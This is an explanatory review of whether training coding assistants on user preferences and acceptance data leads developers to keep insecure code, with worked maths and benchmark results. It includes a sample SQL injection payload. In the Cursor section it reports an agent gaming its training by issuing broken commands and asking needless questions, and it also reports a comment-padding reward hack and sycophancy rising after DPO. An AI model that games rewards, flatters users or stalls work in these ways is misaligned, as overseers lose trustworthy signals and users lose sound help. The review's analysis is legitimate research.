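# Does training coding assistants on user preferences lead developers to accept less secure code?

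## The question, and how insecure code gets from a model into a program

A coding assistant is an AI system that completes, writes, edits or reviews code for a software developer. Companies train the models behind these assistants in several stages, one of which often adjusts the model towards outputs that people prefer. Someone who compares two pieces of code can usually tell which is easier to read and whether each one runs, but it is much harder to tell whether an attacker could exploit them. Training on such preferences may therefore lead developers to accept less secure code than they otherwise would.

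### A query that works and is open to attack

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, describe a participant who needed a JavaScript function to add a student's name and age to a database table. The participant asked an AI assistant, received code that built the database command by joining strings, and copied it. Code of that kind looks roughly like this:

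`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

A developer who tests it with the name Ann and the age 20 finds a new row in the table, and the test passes. But suppose that a visitor to the finished website types the following into the name field:

`Ann', 20); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --`

The quotation mark ends the name early, the semicolon lets a second command begin, and the two hyphens turn whatever is left into a comment. A database that accepts several commands in one request will add Ann and then empty the table. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in. The usual repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever characters it contains. The original and repaired versions both pass the test with Ann, so the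 test gives the developer no reason to prefer the repaired one.

A weakness, such as SQL injection, is a flaw that an attacker may exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that numbers each type of weakness. Its entry for SQL injection, MITRE's *CWE-89*, lists the likelihood of exploit as high.

*False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) names the mistake of assuming that working code is secure, and proposes measuring it as the share of functionally correct outputs that fail on security. That share can be large even for recent systems. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions never mentioned security, and hidden tests checked both function and resistance to attack. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced working code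 for 91.1% of tasks, but code that was also secure for only 25.1%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. On the SQL injection tasks, the combined figures for the six models were 81.9% for working code and 19.4% for code that was also secure. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so these are not rates for everyday programming.

### Three forms of assistant, and what it means to accept code

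Autocomplete suggests code at the cursor while the developer types, and one keystroke accepts it. In chat, the developer describes a problem and copies code from the answer. An agent does more of the work alone. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), an agent combines a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands, and the results of those commands go back into the model's input. The agent can therefore build and test its own code before the developer sees any of it.

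The assistant's own tests may miss the same security flaws as the developer's. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java file that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines, expanded its own test script from 27 to 33 checks and fixed a bug it found along the way. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a default setting that lets the file determine which Java classes the program creates. Two other models used the safe setting and passed all the tests.

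Acceptance here means that a developer chooses to keep the assistant's code, with or without edits. Researchers often have to measure it indirectly. Perry and colleagues, for example, counted copying as acceptance, although a developer may copy code and repair it afterwards.

Developers can also accept insecure code without overtrusting an assistant, that is, without relying on it more than its reliability warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the word "overreliance" and treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. One of their examples is a programmer who accepts vulnerable code in deference to the system, despite knowing enough to do otherwise. They add that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A developer who knowingly keeps a query built by joining strings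 in a throwaway prototype has accepted a weakness without trusting the assistant too much.

### The stages of training

Every assistant of this kind starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, including a great deal of public code. A base model is awkward to use directly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, demonstrates one continuing the text of an instruction instead of following it. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on example requests and good answers, but it does not necessarily address security. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing instruction datasets do not cover security well enough, and that tuned models still produce insecure code much as their base models did. Some weaknesses are therefore present before a model is trained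 on user preferences.

Preference tuning makes a language model more likely to produce the outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

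Many model developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the full training sequence for Tülu 3, an openly documented model: about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Leading commercial models go through many such rounds. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that the model behind Copilot's inline suggestions receives a reward of one if a suggestion passes validation checks and zero otherwise.

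The balance between these methods limits how much preference tuning can explain. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, work on reasoning models and agents often skips preference tuning. Rewarding models for passing tests can also miss insecure code, since the string-built query passes an ordinary test. Wu and colleagues suggest that the current focus on training agents to pass tests could be one reason why the agents' code is so often vulnerable. If so, part of the problem would come from training, but not from preference tuning.

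*Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, uses "instruct" for any base model that has had further training, with or without preference tuning. A comparison between a base model and its instruct version may therefore combine the effects of several training stages, so a difference in security does not show which stage caused it.

### Whose preferences

Preference data can come from two different groups of people. One is annotators, who are hired to compare outputs. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) illustrates this kind of judgement, although it was meant to build a benchmark, not to train a model. Thirty developers with 3 to 16 years of experience chose the program they preferred from pairs of working programs. They had no guidance on what to consider, so they could take security into account but were not prompted to.

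User feedback comes from people using the product for their own work. It includes votes and thumbs up, as well as behaviour such as accepting a suggestion or leaving an edit in place. A user knows the project and may find out within minutes that a suggestion does not run, but a security weakness may stay hidden until somebody attacks the program, long after the product has recorded the suggestion as a success.

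Some preference data involves no new human judgement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs and a simple heuristic produced another 125,000. Results from tuning on such data are evidence about the tuning method, but only weak evidence about what human raters overlook.

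### The suspected chain

The suspicion is that annotators and users judge code without seeing its weaknesses, and preference tuning follows their judgement, so secure code gains nothing over insecure code that reads better. With enough tuning, the model's output would become more pleasing or more convincing, perhaps because its explanations sound surer or because it agrees more readily with the developer's plan. Developers would then check the code less, and more weaknesses would stay in the finished program.

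Parts of this account have some support. In the OLMo 3 work, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after the DPO stage. But any step in the account could be wrong. Raters may prefer careful code for its style and so reward secure habits by accident. Most developers may also already keep whatever passes their tests, in which case a more persuasive assistant can hardly make them keep more.

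### Separating the code from the decision to keep it

The chain involves two quantities, and it helps to keep them apart:

P(insecure code kept) = P(output is insecure) × P(kept unfixed, given that it is insecure)

The first factor describes the assistant's code. The second depends on developers, their tools and the time they have. Training could improve one and worsen the other.

For example, suppose an assistant produces 1,000 pieces of code, 500 of them insecure, and developers keep 40% of the insecure ones without fixing them. Their programs then contain 200 insecure pieces. After preference tuning, only 440 of 1,000 pieces are insecure, but developers keep 50% of those unfixed, so 220 end up in their programs. A benchmark that tests only the model would show an improvement, even though more insecure code ended up in the programs.

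The break-even acceptance rate in this example is about 45.5%, or 200 out of 440. Acceptance could rise to that level without the assistant becoming any more convincing. If the 60 insecure outputs that disappeared were crude ones that developers always caught, developers would still accept the same 200 of the remaining 440. A rise in the acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that anyone has been misled, because the remaining flaws may just be harder to see.

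The second factor is also broader than the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong or insecure outputs that a human judges to be fine. Developers can keep code that they never judged, or that they knew was flawed. The formula covers only the assistant's code, so weaknesses that developers write themselves must be counted separately.

Outside programming, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) made a similar separation in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They studied both how often models sounded certain when they were wrong and how often people relied on the models' answers to trivia questions. Models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were more likely to disregard the hedges in Japanese, and the risk of overreliance remained high.

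### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would tune one base model in two ways that differ only in the preference stage. Both versions would receive the same instruction tuning. One would then learn from ordinary preferences, while the other would receive a comparable amount of further training without that preference signal. Researchers would randomly assign developers to one version, behind the same interface and without telling them which they had. The tasks would need to contain real security decisions, and researchers would test the submitted programs with hidden attacks. They would also log every output and edit so that they could estimate both factors in the formula.

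A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no experiment of this design, though several are close. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how people judged one model's output before and after RLHF, but they judged whether programs were correct, not whether they were secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 developers to the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI, and found no significant difference in the security of their code. Gemini's free and paid versions ran on different underlying models, so even a clear difference between them would not have isolated the effect of tuning.

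Other studies vary something other than the model's training. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals completed one task with Copilot and another without it, which tests the effect of access to an assistant. *HiLDe* (2025) keeps the underlying model the same and changes the interface, whereas answering the question here requires changing the model and keeping the interface the same.

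The models for such an experiment exist. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the team behind Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of tuning, including just before and just after DPO. Those two copies would do for a first attempt, although a difference between them could arise simply because the later one has had more training.

Finding enough developers is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented rise from 20% to 22% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,500 outputs from each version. Detecting the rise in acceptance from 40% to 50% would take only about 385 insecure outputs from each. The real numbers would be higher, because both figures assume that every decision is independent, and decisions by the same developer are not. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026)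 describes recruiting software developers as particularly challenging. The freelance platform Upwork invited 2,138 people on behalf of Jost and colleagues, who ended up with usable data from 159 participants. Of those, 138 had submitted working code.

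## What user preferences record about code

Preference tuning starts from a record of what people chose. It can favour secure code only if security, or something that tends to go with it, influenced those choices.

### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose an assistant offers a developer both versions of the student-table query. Version A joins strings, and version B is parameterised and slightly longer. The developer picks A because it is easier to read. The product stores the request, the chosen version and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice.

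A reward model turns many such records into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each output has a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. If the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, it predicts a 38% chance that the developer will choose A. If the developer does choose A, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that predicted chance, about 0.97, and the next adjustment raises A's score and lowers B's. If the developer had chosen B, the penalty would have been only 0.47 and the scores would have moved less. Over many votes, the scores settle near values that reproduce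 the vote shares, so if A wins 60% of the time, its score ends up about 0.41 above B's.

Reinforcement learning then applies these scores to new answers that nobody votes on. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 20,160 pairs of websites in which a user had picked the better site, then used them to train a model that writes websites. One reward model received only the code, and another received only recordings of an automated agent clicking around the finished site. Training on the recording-based scores produced 35.7% less code than training on the code-only scores, and raised the share of sites that built successfully from 81.3% to 88.5%. The result therefore depends on what information the reward model receives as well as on the votes.

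DPO, which needs no reward model, raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, write out the penalty for each pair, where π is the probability that the model gives to an output, π_ref is the frozen copy's probability, σ is the function that turns a score difference into a Bradley–Terry probability, and β controls how far the model may move:

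penalty = −log σ( β × [ log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) ] )

DPO considers only how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for the winner, 0.2 for the loser and 0.5 for a third, unrated answer. DPO can reach a perfect result by changing these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. This eliminates the loser, but it also makes the winner less likely and the unrated code more likely.

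### What counts as a vote

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen et al., 2025) describes a free Visual Studio Code extension that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the upper one, Shift+Tab accepts the lower one, and either counts as a vote. A developer who wants neither keeps typing. Over three months the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes.

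The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues read as a sign that users considered both. Seven seconds may be enough to compare the layout of two short snippets, but rarely to trace where a variable's contents came from, which a developer often has to do to recognise SQL injection. Users also accepted fewer completions when they had to wait longer, so speed affected the votes too. The researchers left it to future work to study whether accepted code stayed in the file.

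On the Chatbot Arena website, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one. Only about 40% of its coding requests include any existing code, so voters often judge an answer without seeing the program it would have to fit into. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a platform where users can also run and edit both programs before they vote. By running the code, they can see whether a photo gallery works, but not whether a form is open to injection. The platform collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, of which 4,731 gave usable votes. Voters could also comment on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design, but security was not one of the options.

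These votes measure something other than passing tests. Copilot Arena's ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard benchmarks. With so few models the exact figures are uncertain, though the gap is wide. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. It tested whether models follow 30 kinds of coding instruction, such as a maximum line length or a documentation style. On the coding part of Chatbot Arena, a score combining whether the code worked and whether it followed instructions matched people's ratings better than either measure alone. The instructions fall into five categories, including error handling but not security, so the study could not have detected any influence of security on the votes.

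### What developers favoured in the TRACE study

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such votes. Their tool, TRACE, compares developers' choices with those of language models that judge code. They took about 500 votes each from Copilot Arena (completions), Chatbot Arena (chat answers) and EDIT-Bench (edits). EDIT-Bench users highlight some code, type an instruction and choose between two rewritten versions. For completions, the researchers kept only votes for the second suggestion, because a developer may accept the first without looking at the other.

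Thirteen judges then chose between the same pairs. Seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were models trained for judging, and two were reward models. Many judges changed their answer when the two versions swapped places. Even among consistent answers, the best judge agreed with the developer only 68% of the time on completions, 67% on chat and 56% on edits. On a small set of 30 examples, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time on completions, 70% on chat and 67% on edits.

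To explain the choices, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of criteria, or rubric, for each source:

1. GPT-4o read 90 samples in small batches and described how the two versions in each pair differed.
2. Three engineers reviewed 30 samples and wrote down why they preferred one version.
3. A language model merged both sets of observations into ten criteria.
4. GPT-5.1 marked which version in every pair did better on each criterion.
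5. A logistic regression estimated how strongly each criterion predicted the developers' choices, and separate regressions did the same for each judge.

The published results show how much more or less weight developers gave each criterion than the judges did, but not how much developers cared about it in absolute terms. When the researchers pooled the judges, the weights differed significantly on eight criteria. In completions, developers gave more weight than the judges did to explicit, clear code and less to whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour. In one example, a developer chose the version that spelled out the starting case of a loop, while five of eight judges preferred the more compact one. Developers also gave more weight to clarity in edits. In chat, they gave less weight to long explanations and more to solutions that fitted their particular problem.

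The rubrics for completions and for edits each include a criterion for error handling. Neither criterion is among the 35 cases listed in the appendix in which an individual judge differed significantly from the developers. This is hard to interpret, since error handling might strongly influence both developers and judges or have no effect on either. A related criterion for edits, which combines careful data types with error handling, influenced one reward model's choices more than developers' choices. The paper also illustrates one case in which a developer picked the less robust of two edits, which had more comments, while the judge picked the more robust one. This case shows that such choices happen, but not how often.

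None of the three rubrics contains a security criterion. The closest is "Explanatory and Ethical Awareness" in the completion rubric, whose example is masking personal data before logging it. One judge, o3-mini, gave this criterion less weight than developers did. Because the criterion covers both good explanations and ethical care, the result does not show whether developers valued the explanations or the ethical care.

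The study supports the claim that clarity and fit help to explain real votes, and neither requires the code to be secure. It does not show that developers ignore security, because the method can only find criteria on which the sampled pairs visibly differ. The two completions in a typical pair differ by about five lines, so many pairs probably involve no security decision.

### Training on what developers accept

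Companies that sell coding assistants can draw on far more user preferences than public voting sites collect, and some train directly on whether developers accepted a suggestion.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the clearest account. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that handles more than 400 million autocomplete requests a day. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average:

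0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and further edits elsewhere in the file. Cursor releases an updated model, collects reactions and trains again about every two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In the simplified formula, two suggestions with the same chance of acceptance earn the same reward even if one contains an injection flaw. Security affects the reward only when a developer notices the flaw and declines the suggestion.

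Cursor later extended the approach to its agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, convert users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Compared with the previous version, the new agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written.

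The Composer team argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt by the model to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. This is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, which users or engineers soon notice. It is less convincing for security, since most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, when a weakness may still be hidden.

GitHub's approach is less direct. *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code. Its reinforcement learning rewards quality (valid code in the project's style), relevance to the surrounding file, and helpfulness, which includes saving effort and using up-to-date interfaces. Security is not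 among these rewards, although a preference for modern interfaces may steer the model away from some outdated and unsafe functions. An early version earned extra reward by adding too many comments, so GitHub had to introduce a penalty.

GitHub reported in November 2025 that it trains a second model, which predicts a developer's next edit, using rewards from another language model. This grader assesses whether an edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. GitHub then uses developers' behaviour to decide which version to release. It tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer and rejected them all before a later one did well enough in live trials, where developers accepted its suggestions at a 26.5% higher rate and hid them 25.6% less often. Choosing between finished models this way can favour whatever developers like to accept, even if no acceptance data is used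 in training.

Acceptance data may now play a larger part in training. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on interaction data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying this data includes "outputs accepted or modified by you". The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (2026) reports GitHub's claim that earlier training on Microsoft employees' data had already raised acceptance rates. The change excludes business and enterprise customers, and so probably many developers whose employers review code for security.

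The definition of a rejection also matters. The open-source project RLinf offers a version of acceptance training. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, its editor plugin reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. If a developer spends fifteen seconds checking a suggestion for flaws, the plugin has already reported a rejection. Other kinds of feedback have distortions too. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and that flattered people too much.

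### How many raters need to notice

Not every rater has to spot a flaw for security to influence the result. Take an invented pair of programs that do the same job, one secure and one not. A rater notices the flaw with probability q and then always picks the secure version. Raters who miss it choose on other grounds, and the secure version wins only 40% of their votes because its extra checks make it longer. Its total share of the vote is:

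q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.6q

This exceeds one half only if q is greater than 1/6, or about 17%. Below that level, training on the votes makes the model favor the insecure version.

Training can turn a narrow majority of votes into a strong preference in the model. With many votes on the same pair, the DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the model's odds of writing the secure version by the vote's odds for that version, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10. The table assumes a model that starts out equally likely to write either version.

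| Raters who notice the flaw | Votes for the secure version | Bradley–Terry score, secure minus insecure | Secure version's share after full DPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 10% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99% |

The last column exaggerates the effect, because real training stops well short of this point and is spread over many different pairs. But it shows why a modest difference in how many raters notice can matter a great deal.

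The threshold also depends on the invented 40%. If raters who miss the flaw choose the secure version only 30% of the time, q has to exceed about 29%. If they choose it 45% of the time, q has to exceed only about 9%. These raters may not lean against the secure version at all. Chi and colleagues note that reward models that read only code tend to favour longer programs, which could help code with extra checks. Developers in the TRACE study valued explicit code, and a check on a user's input is often explicit. If raters who miss the flaw split evenly, even a small share of raters who notice it gives the secure version a majority.

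### The one direct measurement

Voters on Copilot Arena, Chatbot Arena, EDIT-Bench and BigCodeArena are not asked which version is more secure. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked developers this question in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 207 pairs of Python programs in which a static analyser flagged one version as vulnerable and the other is GPT-4o's repair of it. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair. Nearly all of the team had more than two years of programming experience.

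In 73.9% of pairs, the majority verdict was that the two versions were equally secure. Liu and colleagues count a tie as half right, so the developers scored 59.7% on security, compared with 84.9% on judging which of two programs was correct. The security figures work out to about 47 pairs in which the developers chose the secure version, about 7 in which they chose the vulnerable one, and 153 ties.

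The developers spent about nine minutes on each security or efficiency task, so they were not in a hurry. They reported high or very high confidence in every security judgement. Several language models picked the secure version in more than 97% of pairs, which suggests the differences were not especially subtle. However, some of the ties may have been reasonable, because static analysers sometimes flag code that nobody could exploit.

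Applied to the invented example, these results would give the secure version about half the votes. It would have won about 52% of all votes if 40% of the tied pairs had gone to it, and just under 49% if 35% had. Everyday voters probably notice less than these developers did, because nobody asks them about security and they may decide within seconds. The wording of the question also affected the language models that Liu and colleagues trained to predict preferences. When the researchers removed the instruction to judge security, one model's accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%.

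The same experiment offers the best evidence for a more hopeful view, because when developers saw a difference, they chose the secure version nearly seven times as often as the vulnerable one. Developers who notice a flaw therefore seem to vote for the secure version, and an attentive minority could make the training signal favor security if other voters don't lean strongly against it. Measures of retained code can also reflect flaws found later, since a developer who finds a weakness during review and deletes the code lowers the suggestion's score if the company is still tracking it. Researchers can also avoid relying on voters by building pairs in which the secure version is always marked as preferred, as Yin and colleagues did from a set of programming problems.

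## Whether tuning makes the generated code less secure

Votes and acceptances seldom indicate whether code is secure, so tuning on them could unintentionally make a model write less secure code. Researchers can check this without recruiting developers by giving a model the same tasks before and after tuning and counting the insecure programs. This test measures only the first factor in the formula, the chance that an output is insecure.

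### Before and after instruction tuning

He and colleagues made this comparison for six open models, as a baseline for their own training method. They gave each base model ordinary instruction tuning, without adding any security examples. They trained three coding models on 33,000 programming examples, and three general-purpose models on 18,000 conversations between people and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

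The researchers then gave the model 60 tasks, in each of which it could introduce one particular weakness, and collected 100 programs per task. They discarded programs that did not parse or compile and checked the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. The table shows the percentage of the remaining programs without the weakness.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | Change in points |
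|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | +7.3 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | +8.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | +9.6 |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | +2.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | +3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | +7.6 |

All six models produced the weakness less often after tuning. It appeared in about 35% of the tuned models' programs, compared with about 41% of the base models' programs. He and colleagues emphasise how insecure the tuned models remained. If developers had kept 40% of the base models' insecure programs, they would have to keep more than about 47% of the tuned models' insecure programs for tuning to leave them worse off.

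The smaller gains may be due to chance. If two of the 60 tasks switched from always insecure to always secure, a model's score would rise by 3.3 points, roughly the whole improvement for Phi-2 or Llama2. Code can also look secure because it is broken, as *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out, and the 60 tasks had no functional tests. However, the researchers measured programming ability separately on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and four of the six models improved. Phi-2 and Llama2 did not, and they also had the smallest security gains. Tuning may have improved security simply by making the models better programmers, though six models are too few to be sure.

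The study covers only supervised tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. It offers only indirect evidence about preference tuning. The general-purpose models were trained to imitate commercial models that had been preference-tuned, and the code they generated did not become less secure. But the training conversations covered many subjects besides programming, so the general-purpose models may have learned little about how the commercial models write code.

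Other comparisons add little evidence. In *ASTRAIOS*, Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned StarCoder models of four sizes by seven methods, and between 19% and 38% of the valid programs were insecure. The largest models averaged about 35%, against 25% to 29% for the smaller sizes, but the study did not test the base models. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested both base and tuned models, but instructed them to write insecure code. Most models did so most of the time, and the rates for base and tuned models overlapped substantially.

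### What preference tuning adds

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that measured the security of a model's code immediately before and after tuning on ordinary human preferences. In the closest experiment, Yin and colleagues built pairs of programs and always treated the secure version as preferred. They trained models to imitate the secure version, applied DPO to the pairs, or did both in sequence.

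Imitation alone raised the models' security rates to between 84.2% and 90.3%. DPO alone also improved on the original models, but by less. Adding DPO after imitation made little difference. For one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, the rate fell from 88.9% to 88.3%, a change small enough that it could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that DPO itself does not damage security, but it cannot show what happens when the people choosing the preferred code overlook security flaws.

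Whether tuning makes generated code less secure depends partly on what the training signal favours. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), researchers deliberately gave feedback favouring one insecure default setting, and the model then used it in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so an ordinary capability check would have missed the change. In *PurpCode* (2025), researchers made security one of the goals of reinforcement learning, which improved the model's security by 80% on one benchmark, on top of an earlier gain from teaching it security rules.

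Both experiments used a much more consistent signal than ordinary votes provide, so neither shows how large an effect everyday feedback would have.

MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that the reasoning versions of GPT-5, which work through a problem before answering, passed at least 70% of security tests, while GPT-5-chat passed 52%. The gap could equally well come from tuning the chat version to please people in conversation, from the extra reasoning, or, as the article suggests, from secure examples in the reasoning models' training data.

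### Training on text that is not code

A general assistant also learns from a lot of text unrelated to programming. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether such training can make a model's code less secure. They used two instruction-tuned models, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They trained each copy of these models on 2,000 short online comments, either toxic or harmless and of similar length, and varied the length and intensity of training. They then ran each copy on HumanEval five times.

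The researchers calculated that training on harmless comments raised the vulnerability rate by 16% in relative terms and training on toxic comments raised it by 34%, while the code worked as well as before or better. The difference between toxic and harmless training under matching settings was statistically significant overall (p = 0.004). It was clearer for Llama than for Qwen, where only the pair with the longest training reached significance.

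The vulnerability rate is a questionable measure, however, because it combines warnings from Bandit, which looks for security problems in Python, with warnings from Pylint, which mostly looks for general programming errors and poor style. The researchers filtered out some of the irrelevant warnings, but Pylint still supplied most of the total. Before the extra training, Llama's rates were 13.2% on Pylint and 1.2% on Bandit. After the shortest training on toxic comments, the Pylint rate rose to 17.5%, while the Bandit rate fell to just under 1%. The Bandit rate was higher after training on toxic comments in four of the six matched pairs and lower in the other two.

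The rise after harmless comments also depends heavily on one version of Qwen, whose combined rate rose from 10.0% to 17.8%. Another version, trained for eight times as long on the same kind of text but at a lower learning rate, stayed at 10.0%. Three of the five Llama versions produced working code less often, solving fewer exercises on the first attempt than the original. Qwen solved only about 16% even before the extra training, which is implausibly low for a coding model of its size and may reflect a problem in how the test handled its answers.

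The experiment is a reason to test code security after any further training, including training on conversation. But it is not good evidence that ordinary preference tuning does harm, because the models learned by imitating comments, without anyone ranking their answers.

### How secure the code is now

Veracode, a company that sells application security testing, has run more than 100 models through its own test of 80 programming tasks. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), each task can be coded in a secure or an insecure way, and models wrote the insecure version 45% of the time in the 2025 edition. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across four rounds of testing.

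The newest round of tests in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covered 11 models. GPT-5.5 had the highest security pass rate, at 68%, and six others scored between 50% and 53%. Constantin (2026) adds in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the average began at 55% and that nearly all the code compiles. But a program can compile and pass the security check without doing what it was written to do. It is also unclear how long the stall has lasted, since Constantin describes one year of testing and Veracode mentions four years.

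eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that scores varied little by type of model. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Large models scored 53%, compared with 51% for medium and small ones, and reasoning models scored 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. Scores differed far more by programming language, with 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Most of these group averages are below the headline 56%, so they probably come from a different selection of models.

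A second test from July 2026 also checked whether the code worked. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on 200 tasks given to two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report ran the study with funding from Checkmarx, another application security company, which says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Answers counted as secure if they lacked the specific flaw the task was designed to expose, so they could still contain other flaws.

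The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Lagonsin reports that 24% to 36% of all answers were both functional and secure, but Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives that range as the share of working code that was secure. In that case, about 20% to 34% of all answers would be both functional and secure. In one part of the test, the model that most often wrote correct code also had the worst security score.

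Some of the tasks came from SusVibes, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects and introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, 79.3% of the agents' solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure. *Is AI Coding Safe?*, by Endor Labs, another security vendor, extends the benchmark to newer agents. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor scored 84.4% on function but only 7.8% on security, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scored 62.6% and 17.3%. Even these scores may be too high, because Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* found agents reproducing published fixes that they had memorised in training.

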